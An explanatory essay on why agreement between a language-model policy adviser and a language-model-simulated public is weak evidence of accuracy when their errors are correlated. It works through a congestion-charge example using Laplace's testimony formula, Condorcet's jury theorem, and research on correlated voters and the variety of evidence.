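# Why agreement between predictors with correlated errors is weak evidence of accuracy

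## What are the adviser and the simulated public predicting, and when do they agree?

Two predictors have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong about the same questions. Their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between predictors whose errors are independent, because the second answer may only repeat the first one's mistake. This is an old problem in statistics, voting theory and psychological testing. It now also arises in policy advice, because the same kind of software can both recommend a policy and simulate the public that would live under it.

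Suppose a city plans a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. The council wants to know whether most residents will support the charge six months after it starts. Officials use a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, as an adviser, and it answers yes. They then have a language model play 1,000 residents, and 56% of these simulated residents also say yes. The two answers agree, and the council has to decide how much the second adds to the first.

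A language model computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment from the text so far, chooses one, and repeats. Its developers train it on a large amount of text and then train it further to answer questions. When the officials paste in the city's plan and ask for a forecast, the reply draws on the plan and on whatever the training text contained about charges in London, Stockholm and elsewhere. The adviser has no new traffic counts or interviews to use unless someone connects it to tools or data that supply them.

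The simulated public uses the same model. Each request begins with a persona, which is a description of one resident, such as a 58-year-old nurse who rents in an outer district and drives to a hospital in the centre. The model answers as that person, and a script records the answer. After 1,000 requests, the script has counted 560 yeses. For the council's yes-or-no question, that majority counts as a single yes, as 510 yeses would have.

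Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026), in *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, built a simulated public of this sort from real people. They turned 514 German survey respondents into personas with 57 attributes each, from income to experience with different fuels. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to rate, on a six-point scale, each persona's willingness to vote for a party that wants to phase out new combustion-engine cars. They repeated this for 16 rounds, each representing a quarter, and included the persona's recent answers and the current level of support in each prompt. Support drifted upward, and more personas ended at the top of the scale with German prompts than with English ones. One persona stayed at six throughout under a climate-minded style of prompt but fell to four in the third round under a neutral style. Both runs simulated the same respondent, so the answers depended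 partly on the wording of the prompt.

### Three claims about one charge

People easily confuse three claims about the charge: that most residents will support it, that residents will drive less, and that it is a good policy. A poll or referendum can settle the first, and traffic counts can largely settle the second. The third also depends on value judgments, for instance about who should pay.

The congestion charge that Gothenburg, Sweden, introduced in January 2013 shows that what a policy does, whether the public supports it and whether it is good policy are separate questions. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2014), in *The Gothenburg congestion charge*, found that traffic across the charging boundary fell by 12% during charged hours. Support grew after the charge began, but 57% still voted against it in a consultative referendum in September 2014. The council kept the charge. West and Börjesson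 (2016), in *The Gothenburg Congestion charges*, calculated a positive net benefit to society but also found that low-income citizens pay a larger share of their income, so two people could accept every figure in that analysis and still disagree about whether the charge was good policy.

A perfect traffic forecast would not have helped much to predict the vote, either. In *Explaining voting behavior in the Gothenburg congestion tax referendum*, Hansla, Hysing and colleagues (2017) concluded that what mattered to voters was whether the charge fitted their basic values, whether they backed the projects it paid for, and whether they trusted the institutions that introduced it, rather than the outcomes of the charge. New York looked similar early on. Two months after its toll began, voters opposed it by 54% to 41% in a Quinnipiac University poll (2025). Over the toll's first full year, the MTA,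 the region's transit authority, reported 11% less traffic in the charged zone.

To score even a single claim, somebody has to decide which of several questions it answers. The traffic reduction in Gothenburg took about eight months to settle at 12%, so forecasts for month six and month twelve would be scored against different numbers. Traffic fell by 9% on a sample of inner-city streets, but the city had also taken road space for bus lanes, and Börjesson and Kristoffersson attribute only 3 to 5 percentage points of that fall to the charge. "Support" is just as ambiguous, because a resident may tolerate a charge, like it, or vote for a party that promises it, and not all residents vote in a referendum.

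Two predictors agree only when they give the same answer to the same question. In the invented city, the first claim, that most residents will support the charge six months after it starts, was the only one officials put to both the adviser and the simulated public. If the adviser had instead recommended the charge as good policy, and 56% of the personas had said they liked the idea today, both responses would have been favourable, but they would not have counted as agreement because they answered different questions.

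### Being right together and being wrong together

Accuracy is the probability that a predictor's answer is correct on a stated class of questions. For the council, a natural class is whether most residents of a city will support a given transport measure six months after it starts, across many cities and measures. An adviser that gets 80 of 100 such questions right has an accuracy of about 80%. The council can't measure accuracy from its own case alone, because that is a single question whose answer isn't known yet.

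The error correlation, φ, measures how much two predictors tend to be wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If the adviser and the simulated public tend to miss the same unpopular charges, φ is high.

We can't estimate φ from how often the adviser and the simulated public agree, because accurate predictors agree often just by both being right. If two predictors have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and unrelated errors, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of the questions. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on computer vision, calculates that two observers with 95% accuracy and unrelated errors match 90.5% of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) make the same point about language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two independent models with 90%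 accuracy are both right on 81% of items, so they agree on at least that share. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers also match, which raises agreement to 82%.

Correlated errors raise agreement by another route. When both predictors have accuracy a, they are wrong together on a share (1 − a)² + φa(1 − a) of the questions. For 100 yes-or-no questions, three pairs of predictors would on average do as follows:

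| Accuracy of each | φ | Both right | Both wrong | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 0 | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 72 | 12 | 16 |

The pair with 90% accuracy agrees on 82 questions, and the correlated pair with 80% accuracy agrees on 84. Someone who saw only these agreement rates would think the pairs were equally good, or slightly prefer the correlated pair, even though it makes twelve shared mistakes and the other pair makes one.

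Goel and colleagues start from error consistency, a correction that other researchers devised to compare image classifiers with people. It subtracts the agreement expected from the two accuracies alone from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest difference possible. For the correlated pair that is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5; for the pair at 90% it is zero. When the two accuracies are equal, as they are here, the result equals φ. But the calculation requires the accuracies, which are ordinarily measured against an answer key, a set of answers known to be correct from a source outside the predictors.

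In the stricter sense, the adviser and the simulated public have "unrelated errors" if their answers are conditionally independent given the truth. This means that among cities where most residents came to support the charge, a yes from the adviser does not change the chance of a yes from the simulated public, and the same holds among cities where most did not. Their answers will still be correlated across all the cities, because both depend on the truth.

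This is close to φ = 0 but not quite the same. Suppose each predictor is right 95% of the time where support arrives and 65% of the time where it does not, with equally many cities of each kind, and suppose the two predictors' errors are independent within each kind of city. Each predictor is then 80% accurate overall, but φ is about 0.14, only because both are wrong more often about the unpopular charges.

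Conditional independence usually fails because of a common cause, something that influences both predictors' answers. For example, support for Stockholm's charge rose after it began, and training text with a lot about Stockholm could tilt both the adviser and the personas towards yes in a city where support will not rise. If officials use one model in both roles, the model itself is a common cause. A sound recent poll included in both prompts would also be a common cause, but while it would make the answers match, it would probably make both of them better too.

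A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the adviser answers yes in 80% of the cities where most residents later support the charge, and in 20% of the cities where they do not, its yes has a likelihood ratio of 4 and turns even odds into four to one. The odds can then be multiplied by the full ratio for the simulated public's yes only if the two answers are conditionally independent, given whether most residents later support the charge. If the simulated public were a perfect copy of the adviser, its yes would add no evidence.

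### Systems that join policy work to simulated residents

The pairing of an adviser with a simulated public exists outside this invented city. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public institutions increasingly use AI to anticipate how communities will react. It names no agency that does so, but the published research is more specific.

The study closest to the congestion-charge case is *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025). It used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to represent communities in Chicago and Houston in a mock referendum on 27 transit packages, each combining a fare, a sales tax and a fee on drivers such as a congestion charge. In place of the adviser, a conventional mathematical model of travel demand ranked the same packages by travellers' welfare. The simulated votes broadly matched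 the rankings, except that they were less favourable to taxes. This match is weak corroboration because the simulated voters were briefed with the travel model's estimates, so the two sides shared evidence. The votes and rankings also measured different things, since a community may not prefer the package that maximises welfare.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform, Onelink-Community, that combines the adviser and the simulated public. An operator states a research goal, and either the operator or a language model writes the questionnaire. A model then answers as each resident. The platform turns the answers into a policy report on acceptance, likely friction and fairness, with suggested revisions, and the operator can use that report in the next round of questions. The real data are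 two-hour interviews with 92 residents of one urban community and their answers to 50 questions about matters such as lifts and parking. Even the best version reproduced only 51.6% of individual residents' held-out answers. The bigger problem for the council is that the report is based on the simulated answers, so its finding that residents accept a policy is not a second prediction.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for policies to address harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. A language model rewrites short stories about a harm as if a given set of policies were in force. OpenAI's o3-mini then scores the old and new versions for severity, reach and plausibility in place of lay readers, and a search algorithm looks for good combinations of policies among about two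 billion. Lay participants proposed and rated the policies, the research team estimated costs, and 109 US raters scored the 18 test stories. On those stories, the model's severity scores correlated with the human ones at 0.79.

This system estimates perceived harm, as Barnett and colleagues stress, so its results show how a policy looks to people and only indirectly whether it works. Language models also write the story in which a policy succeeds and then grade it. Barnett and colleagues argue that a grader's bias toward model-written text would inflate the scores without changing how the policies rank. That seems right if the bias is the same for every policy. But if the models are too optimistic about one kind of measure, such as transparency rules, that optimism would affect both the writing and the grading and move that measure up the ranking.

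In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) studied 20 policies from Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026. The government was the adviser, and a language model only paraphrased the policies and played the public. GPT-5-mini rated each policy on six-point scales, using 3,200 personas drawn from the Canadian records of an international survey of adult skills. Ratings fell in the upper half of the scale 99.5% of the time for support, 56.4% for expected personal benefit, and 35.9% for effectiveness in improving adults' AI literacy. For a privacy reform, every valid answer gave upper-half support, but only 10.7% of answers rated it that high for literacy, which a privacy law isn't mainly meant to improve. An official who had asked only about support would have seen near-unanimity and missed the lower ratings for benefit and effectiveness. Das and colleagues do not offer the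 ratings as estimates of Canadian opinion, and they leave the comparison with human answers to future work.

In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which personas debate a policy and a report sets out where they still differ. They designed it around needs that United Nations stakeholders had expressed, and they similarly warn that its output is not a consultation with the population.

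## How much should a second, agreeing prediction raise confidence?

Suppose the adviser and the majority of the simulated public are each right about 70% of transport measures like the congestion charge, both among measures that prove popular and among those that don't. Suppose too that the council starts out thinking support and no support equally likely. If the adviser predicts that most residents will support the charge, the probability that they will rises to 70%. If the simulated public agrees, the size of any further increase depends on φ, the correlation between the two predictors' errors.

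As before, two predictors that each have accuracy a are both wrong on a share (1 − a)² + φa(1 − a) of the questions. If each predictor is scored 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, its score has variance a(1 − a), and φ is the covariance of the two scores divided by this variance. The covariance is therefore φa(1 − a), and it equals the share of questions on which both are wrong minus the (1 − a)² expected if their errors were independent.

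Each predictor's accuracy stays fixed. An extra question on which both are wrong therefore has to come out of the questions on which only one was wrong, and the books balance only if there is also one more question on which both are right:

both right = a² + φa(1 − a).

When the two agree, the odds that they are right are the share "both right" divided by the share "both wrong". Taking out the adviser's own odds, a/(1 − a), leaves the factor that agreement contributes:

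(a + φ(1 − a)) / ((1 − a) + φa).

The top is the chance that the simulated public is right when the adviser is right. The bottom is the chance that it is wrong when the adviser is wrong. With a = 0.7:

| φ | Public matches a right adviser | Public matches a wrong adviser | Factor | Confidence after agreement | How often they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 0.845 | 58% |
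| 0.4 | 82% | 58% | 1.41 | 0.767 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 86% | 1.09 | 0.718 | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.70 | 100% |

The more often two predictors agree, the less each agreement should raise confidence. If they agree on 92% of questions, an agreement raises it by less than two percentage points.

The top row follows a formula from Laplace's *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of the 1820 edition of his treatise on probability. If two witnesses who each tell the truth with probability p attest the same fact, it is true with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is 0.845 for p = 0.7. Laplace warned that this holds only if the fact was as likely as not beforehand. If only one in five such charges won majority support, two independent yeses would raise the council's probability of support from 0.20 to 0.58. Two yeses with φ = 0.4 would raise it to 0.45, and the council should still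 predict that the charge won't win majority support.

Laplace's formula also requires conditional independence. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes called this assumption "exceedingly important" for combining measurements. He noted that it can fail when we learn from earlier errors that we were wrong about the measuring conditions.

### What disagreement does

If the simulated public had said no, exactly one of the two predictors would be right. Each has the same probability, a(1 − a)(1 − φ), of being the only one that is right, so the council's confidence would return to 0.5 for any φ below 1, as long as disagreement is possible. Laplace reached the same result for two equally truthful witnesses who contradict each other.

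Correlation makes disagreement rarer but doesn't make it weaker evidence. At φ = 0.8, agreement raises the council's confidence by 1.8 percentage points, while disagreement lowers it by 20. A highly correlated second prediction therefore adds almost no reassurance when it agrees, but is still a useful warning when it disagrees. The council can't rely on getting that warning, because the adviser is wrong on about 30 of 100 such questions and the simulated public disagrees on only about four of those 30.

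All this assumes equal accuracy, which matters more than it looks. Let the adviser be right 80% of the time and the simulated public 60%, with φ = 0.4. Out of 1,000 questions, they would do roughly as follows:

| | Public right | Public wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 558 | 242 |
| Adviser wrong | 42 | 158 |

When the adviser and the simulated public agree, the adviser is right 78% of the time, slightly less than its usual 80%. When they disagree, it is right 85% of the time. This happens because the simulated public repeats 79% of the adviser's mistakes but only 70% of its correct answers. With these accuracies, agreement should lower confidence in the adviser whenever the correlation between their errors, φ, is above about 0.27. A council that always counts agreement as a reason for more confidence, however small, would be wrong here.

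### Combining experts who share information

Statisticians faced the same problem when combining several experts' forecasts. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) built a model that allows for dependence between the experts and found that the combined forecast was quite sensitive to the strength of that dependence.

A small example with normally distributed errors shows how much the best estimate depends on the correlation between them. Suppose the adviser forecasts that 54% of residents will support the charge, with a typical error of 5 points, and the simulated public puts it at 60%, with a typical error of 10. If the errors are independent and the council has no other information, the best estimate is 55.2%, with four fifths of the weight on the adviser's forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the simulated public gets no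 weight. At 0.8 its weight is negative and the best estimate is 52%, lower than either forecast. This happens because the two errors tend to go in the same direction and the simulated public's error is usually larger, so a simulated result well above the adviser's forecast suggests that both are too high.

The dependence often comes from evidence that both experts have seen. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) examines this case. Suppose the adviser's yes has a likelihood ratio of 4, with a factor of 2 from a local poll and a factor of 2 from other evidence. The simulated public's yes also has a ratio of 4, with a factor of 2 from the same poll and a factor of 2 from different evidence. Multiplying 4 by 4 counts the poll twice. Counting it once gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which raises even odds to a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.94. If both answers were based entirely on the poll,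 the combined ratio would stay at 4. The calculation is easy if officials know what evidence the predictors share. They can see that they pasted the same poll into both prompts, but they can't see which articles about Stockholm influenced both answers.

If two forecasters both give an event a 70% chance, a decision maker might simply adopt 70%. Clemen and Winkler (1990), in *Unanimity and Compromise Among Probability Forecasters*, called this the unanimity principle and used a large set of weather forecasts to compare how closely several Bayesian models followed it. For well-calibrated forecasters in the simple setting above, 70% is correct only at φ = 1, where they are in effect one forecaster. If each reached 70% on separate evidence, the decision maker should adopt a higher probability, 84.5%.

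In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed panels of experts who had answered questions whose answers later became available. How closely the experts agreed did not predict how well their panel performed. We would expect this result if panels differ a lot in how much error their members share, although other explanations are possible.

### Questions with more than two answers

With more than two options, two wrong answers need not match, so agreement becomes stronger evidence.

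Suppose the council asks what residents' main objection will be: the cost, unfairness to the outer districts, traffic diverted into side streets, or distrust of how the city will spend the money. Let q be the chance that two wrong answers coincide. If whether one predictor is right has no bearing on whether the other is, confidence after agreement is

a² / (a² + q(1 − a)²).

With a = 0.7 and wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options, the chance q that two wrong predictions match is 1/3, and confidence reaches 0.942. But wrong answers seldom spread evenly. If cost is the most commonly discussed objection and both predictors tend to choose it when they are wrong, q might be 0.6, and confidence drops to 0.901. At q = 1, confidence is 0.845, the same as for a yes-or-no question. Laplace described the even-spread case using tickets drawn from an urn, and he also saw its weakness,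 which is that a witness more easily mistakes the drawn ticket for one that resembles it.

The two forms of dependence can also occur together. With q = 0.6 and φ = 0.4, confidence after agreement is 0.846, so the four-option question no longer has any advantage over a yes-or-no question with independent errors. The values of φ and q for actual language models have to be measured.

Disagreement lowers confidence more here than on a yes-or-no question, because both predictors may be wrong in different ways. With q = 1/3 and φ = 0, the adviser has a 44% chance of being right after a disagreement. At φ = 0.4 that falls to 34%, so correlation now makes disagreement stronger evidence against both predictors.

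Agreement on something improbable is only sometimes especially convincing. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) discusses "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an unlikely report from several independent witnesses earns more trust than a likely one would. Two of Laplace's urn examples show when this reasoning works. In the first, somebody draws one of 1,000 numbered tickets, and two independent witnesses, each right 70% of the time, both name number 417. The probability that they are right is about 0.9998, since two mistaken witnesses would rarely choose the same wrong number. In the second, somebody draws a ball from an urn with 999 black balls and one white, and both witnesses say it was white. Drawing the white ball also had a prior probability of one in a thousand, but the probability that they are right is only about 0.005, because a witness who is mistaken about a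 black ball can only say it was white.

If the adviser and the simulated public both predicted, unprompted, that the fiercest opposition would come from allotment holders in one outer district, the council would have reason to take the prediction seriously. It would have much less reason if one newspaper column in the training text had made that claim. Laplace made the equivalent point about witnesses, whose shared account is much less likely to be true if they could hear one another.

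### Predictors that say yes to nearly everything

The formulas so far treat a yes and a no as equally trustworthy. Suppose each predictor says yes to 97% of the measures that win majority support and to 95% of those that don't, with independent errors within each group. If the two groups are equally large, the predictors agree on 92% of the measures, as often as the pair with 70% accuracy and φ = 0.8. Two yeses tell the council very little, because their likelihood ratio is (0.97/0.95)², or 1.04, which raises the chance of support only from 0.5 to 0.51. Two noes are more informative, with a ratio of (0.03/0.05)², or 0.36, which lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0.26.

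If both predictors always said yes, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it should not raise confidence. Such predictors could still score well on accuracy. If 80% of measures win support, a program that always prints "yes" is 80% accurate, and two copies of it always agree.

In a study by Das and colleagues, simulated Canadians supported AI policies almost unanimously, which may be an example of this. To find out, one would have to ask the same personas to rate policies that real Canadians dislike.

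### When less varied evidence confirms more

Philosophers of science discuss these questions in terms of the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that this intuitive thesis can fail.

In one model, an instrument is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whether or not the hypothesis is true. Let r be the probability that an instrument of unknown type is reliable, and y the probability that a randomiser gives a positive report. Two positive reports from one instrument then confirm the hypothesis more than two from independent instruments whenever (1 − r)(1 − y) > 1/2, which requires both r and y to be low. When y is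 low, a randomiser is unlikely to give two positive reports, so two from the same instrument suggest that it is reliable and therefore that the hypothesis is true.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources seldom behave like this. A researcher who computes the same correlation coefficient twice from the same data gets the same number twice, whether or not the coefficient is good evidence for the causal claim. Claveau's other example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 seemed to measure neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a systematic error, and running the identical set-up again would have reproduced it. A measurement by another group, ICARUS, was more useful because it used a different detector, though with the same neutrino beam.

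Claveau therefore replaced the randomiser with a source that has a fixed bias and always says yes or always says no. Here is what the two versions give for r = 0.2 and y = 0.2, where y in Claveau's version is the chance that an unreliable source is one that always says yes:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 2.25 | 0.692 |
| Two yeses from independent sources | 5.06 | 0.835 |
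| Two yeses from one source that may be a randomiser | 7.25 | 0.879 |
| Two yeses from one source that may have a fixed bias | 2.25 | 0.692 |

The two-predictor formula, in which correlation can only weaken the evidence from agreement between equally accurate predictors, does not apply to the third row. It assumes that correlation is equally strong whether the claim is true or false, and Bovens and Hartmann's instrument breaks that assumption. If the hypothesis is true, using one instrument instead of two raises the chance of two yeses from 13% to 23%. If it is false, the chance rises only from 2.6% to 3.2%. Correlation weakens the evidence when it makes predictors wrong together, but here most of the agreement it adds is on correct answers.

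A language model can behave in either way. Developers usually let it choose its words partly at random, so its answers may vary from run to run when the training text contains little relevant information. If the officials ask the adviser the same question ten times and get five yeses and five noes, they learn that it was guessing. Ten yeses rule out that kind of guessing but not a bias in the training text, because a biased adviser would also say yes ten times. Bias is the bigger worry for the council, so Claveau's version fits its case better.

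Later work has found more exceptions, some of them very small. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, by Osimani and Landes, describes a model in which even a good study sometimes errs, and a biased one, perhaps sponsored by a drug company, is more likely to report an effect. In their worked example, an ordinary study reports an effect in 95% of cases where there is one and 20% where there is not, while a sponsored study always reports a real effect. They find that repeating the same set-up confirms more than switching to another if the sponsored study's false-positive rate is below 21%. But a study biased towards reporting an effect must also have a rate above the ordinary 20%, so the exception holds only between 20% and 21%. At 20.5%, with an even chance that a study is biased, two positive results have a likelihood ratio of 23.19 from one set-up and 23.18 from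 two, a difference too small to matter to anyone commissioning a study.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found a potentially more important exception, which concerns variety in the questions and can arise even when the source is probably reliable. Suppose the officials ask the adviser about two signs of public support, whether local shops will endorse the charge and whether an opposition party will drop its promise to abolish the charge. Each has a 30% chance if most residents come to support the charge and a 10% chance if they don't. The adviser has an 80% chance of being reliable, and if it is unreliable, it is equally likely to say yes to everything or no to everything. If the officials start out 50% confident that most residents will come to support the charge, one yes raises their confidence to 65%. A yes to the other question then lowers it to 61%, because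 two yeses to unlikely events make it more likely that the adviser says yes to everything. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

Researchers disagree about whether partial independence causes further problems. Claveau found that making two sources somewhat more independent could weaken their joint support, but only when each had less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's way of measuring partial independence is inconsistent and that these cases do not arise under a simpler measure. The council can ignore this dispute, because an adviser with so little chance of being reliable would hardly be worth consulting.

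A related debate concerns scientific models that share core assumptions but make different simplifications. Scientists often build several such models and become more confident when the results match. Harris (2021) argued in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that a well-known defence of this practice fails because it requires a kind of probabilistic independence that such models cannot have. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts much of the criticism but argues that agreement can add some confidence without full independence, though high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent of the others.

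Like two of these models, the adviser and the simulated public share a common core, the language model, and differ in their prompts. If two predictors are equally accurate and better than chance, the two-predictor formula supports the modest claim, since agreement multiplies the odds by more than 1 whenever φ is below 1. Agreement may not raise the odds when one predictor is more accurate than the other. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 60%, agreement lowered confidence in the adviser even though the errors were far from fully dependent.

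## Does a larger majority help when the voters share evidence?

The simulated public is a group of 1,000 personas, most of whom said yes. The classic argument for trusting a majority more than any one of its members is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to yes-or-no questions with a correct answer, and it assumes that all voters have the same accuracy, which is above one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

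| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If three independent voters are each correct 70% of the time, all three are correct 34.3% of the time and exactly two are correct 44.1% of the time, so the majority is correct 78.4% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the share who are correct rarely strays more than a few points from 70%, so it almost never falls below half.

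Adding voters can also lower accuracy if the new voters are less accurate. When two voters with 60% accuracy join one with 80% accuracy, the majority of the three is right only 74.4% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

The same reasoning explains why opinion polls work. If 60% of residents support the charge, a randomly chosen resident who answers honestly will give the majority's answer 60% of the time, and a sample of 101 will show the right majority 98% of the time. We can treat the personas' answers as votes on whether most residents will support the charge, but the same calculation applies only if the personas' errors are independent. If they were, and each persona were right only 55% of the time, the majority of 1,000 would be right about 99.9% of the time.

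The personas' errors are almost certainly not independent. The officials' script sends each request separately, so no persona sees another's answer. This stops the personas from influencing one another, but they still have common causes, including the language model, its training text and the city's plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to infer independent errors from the absence of influence. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, think in the same concepts and sit in the same hot room. If one juror gets the verdict right, the witnesses were probably honest, so the other jurors are more likely to have got it right too.

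### Three voters with the same correlation

Three voters might each be right 70% of the time, with an error correlation φ of 0.4 between every pair. These numbers determine how often both voters in any given pair are right, but not how often all three are.

One option is to assume that there is no three-way correlation beyond what the pairs already imply. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, use a formula for this case. For three voters with accuracy a, it reduces to

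majority accuracy = 3a² − 2a³ − 3φa(1 − a)(2a − 1).

With a = 0.7 and φ = 0.4, the majority is right 68.3% of the time, so the council would do better to ask one voter, who is right 70% of the time. Three independent voters are more accurate than one by a(1 − a)(2a − 1), and the last term of the formula subtracts 3φ times that amount. The advantage therefore disappears at φ = 1/3, whatever the voters' accuracy.

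Suppose instead that on 40% of questions all three voters copy one answer, which is right 70% of the time, and on the rest they answer independently. Every pair still has φ = 0.4, but the majority is right 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 78.4% = 75.0% of the time.

| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34.3% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
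| φ = 0.4, no further three-way correlation | 51.9% | 16.4% | 21.4% | 10.3% | 68.3% |
| φ = 0.4, shared draw on 40% of questions | 48.6% | 26.5% | 11.3% | 13.6% | 75.0% |

The difference comes from the split votes. Without further three-way correlation, a two-to-one majority is right only 43% of the time. A council that followed unanimous votes but sided with the lone dissenter after every split would be right 73.4% of the time. Under this rule, an extra vote can hurt an option. The survey in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) credits Shapley and Grofman (1984) with showing that, for some patterns of correlation, such a rule is more reliable than majority rule.

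Adding two more voters widens the gap, lowering the majority's accuracy to 62.5% in the first arrangement and raising it to 78.2% in the second. The first arrangement can't be extended to many more voters, because seven voters who are each 70% accurate can't have φ = 0.4 for every pair without some higher-order correlation. For 1,001 voters, the largest possible φ is about 0.002. Kaniovski and Zaigraev therefore recommend the model for committees and expert groups rather than electorates. It would suit a simulated public only if the personas' errors were almost uncorrelated.

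In other models, the correlation can persist in a crowd of any size. Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced one in 1989 in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. Berg and Ladha studied another in the 1990s, in which opinions spread like a contagion. It can be represented by an urn that starts with, for example, seven white balls for correct votes and three black ones for errors. Each voter draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour, so every vote makes the next one more likely to match it.

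These models can produce very different crowds from voters who look the same in pairs. In each row below, every voter is right 70% of the time and φ is about 0.09:

| Source of the correlation | Accuracy of the majority in a very large crowd |
|---|---|
| On 9% of questions, everyone copies one draw | 97% |
| Contagion, as in the urn | 91% |
| Each voter copies a leader with probability 0.3 | 70% |

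The result in the last row depends on whether the copying probability is above a threshold. When the leader is wrong, a voter who copies with probability 0.3 is right only 0.7 × 70% = 49% of the time, so the majority of a large enough crowd will almost certainly be wrong too. If the copying probability were 0.25, the figure would be 52.5%, and a large enough crowd would almost certainly outvote the leader. A good leader can also make the majority more reliable. Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders have this effect under certain conditions.

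How much weight a council should give its personas' majority thus depends on their accuracy, their pairwise correlation, and where that correlation comes from.

### When everyone reads the same evidence

Much of the correlation between jurors' errors comes from the evidence they share. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a large enough jury would almost never be misled by the hair. That would make sense if each new juror brought separate evidence, but real jurors all examine the same hair.

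Their model has three steps. The truth (guilty or not guilty) produces evidence, such as testimony and the defendant's manner in court. Each juror interprets that evidence, then votes. The truth affects the votes only through the evidence, and the votes are independent once the evidence is fixed. In Condorcet's model, the votes are independent once the truth is fixed, which is a much stronger assumption when the jurors have all sat through the same trial.

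Dietrich and List define a juror's competence as the chance of matching the verdict of an ideal observer, who doesn't know the truth but makes the best possible use of the evidence. Evidence is misleading if even this observer would reach the wrong verdict. If every juror is more likely than not to match the ideal observer, the majority becomes almost certain to match that observer as the jury grows. But the ideal observer is sometimes wrong, so the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

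Suppose the evidence about a congestion charge is misleading 20% of the time, whether or not the charge will be popular, and each voter reads it correctly 70% of the time. A voter is right after reading good evidence correctly or misreading misleading evidence, so each voter is right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. A majority vote among three voters is right 67% of the time, among eleven 75%, and among 101 almost exactly 80%, which is the upper limit for any number of voters.

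If the council starts with even odds, even a unanimous vote can't raise the probability of majority support above 80%. Three unanimous yeses raise it to 75.6%, five to 79.1%, and eleven to just under 80%. Someone who took the eleven for independent voters with 62% accuracy would calculate 99.5%. No number of yeses from these voters has a likelihood ratio above 4, so if only one in five such charges won majority support, even a million unanimous yeses would leave the council at 50%.

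For the same reason, Dietrich and List conclude that even a unanimous jury, however large, may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the standard were 95% and the evidence were as unreliable as in this example, no jury could meet it.

They also illustrate the dependence with an outside observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors all voted to acquit. The observer will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to be wrong as well. With the numbers above, the eleventh juror's chance of error rises from 38% to 70%, whereas under Condorcet's assumptions it would stay at 38%.

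The pairwise correlation in this example is only about 0.11, which many people would call weak. The majority vote of an unlimited crowd would still be right on at most 80% of questions, because the other 20% mislead most of the voters.

The same ceiling applies to a simulated public, even though its personas differ in age, income and commute and so may draw on different parts of the training text. In an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2002) allowed jurors to miss some of the evidence, as long as whatever each juror used came from the same pool. If articles about Stockholm tilt the personas towards yes, adding another thousand personas won't correct the tilt, because they will draw on the same articles.

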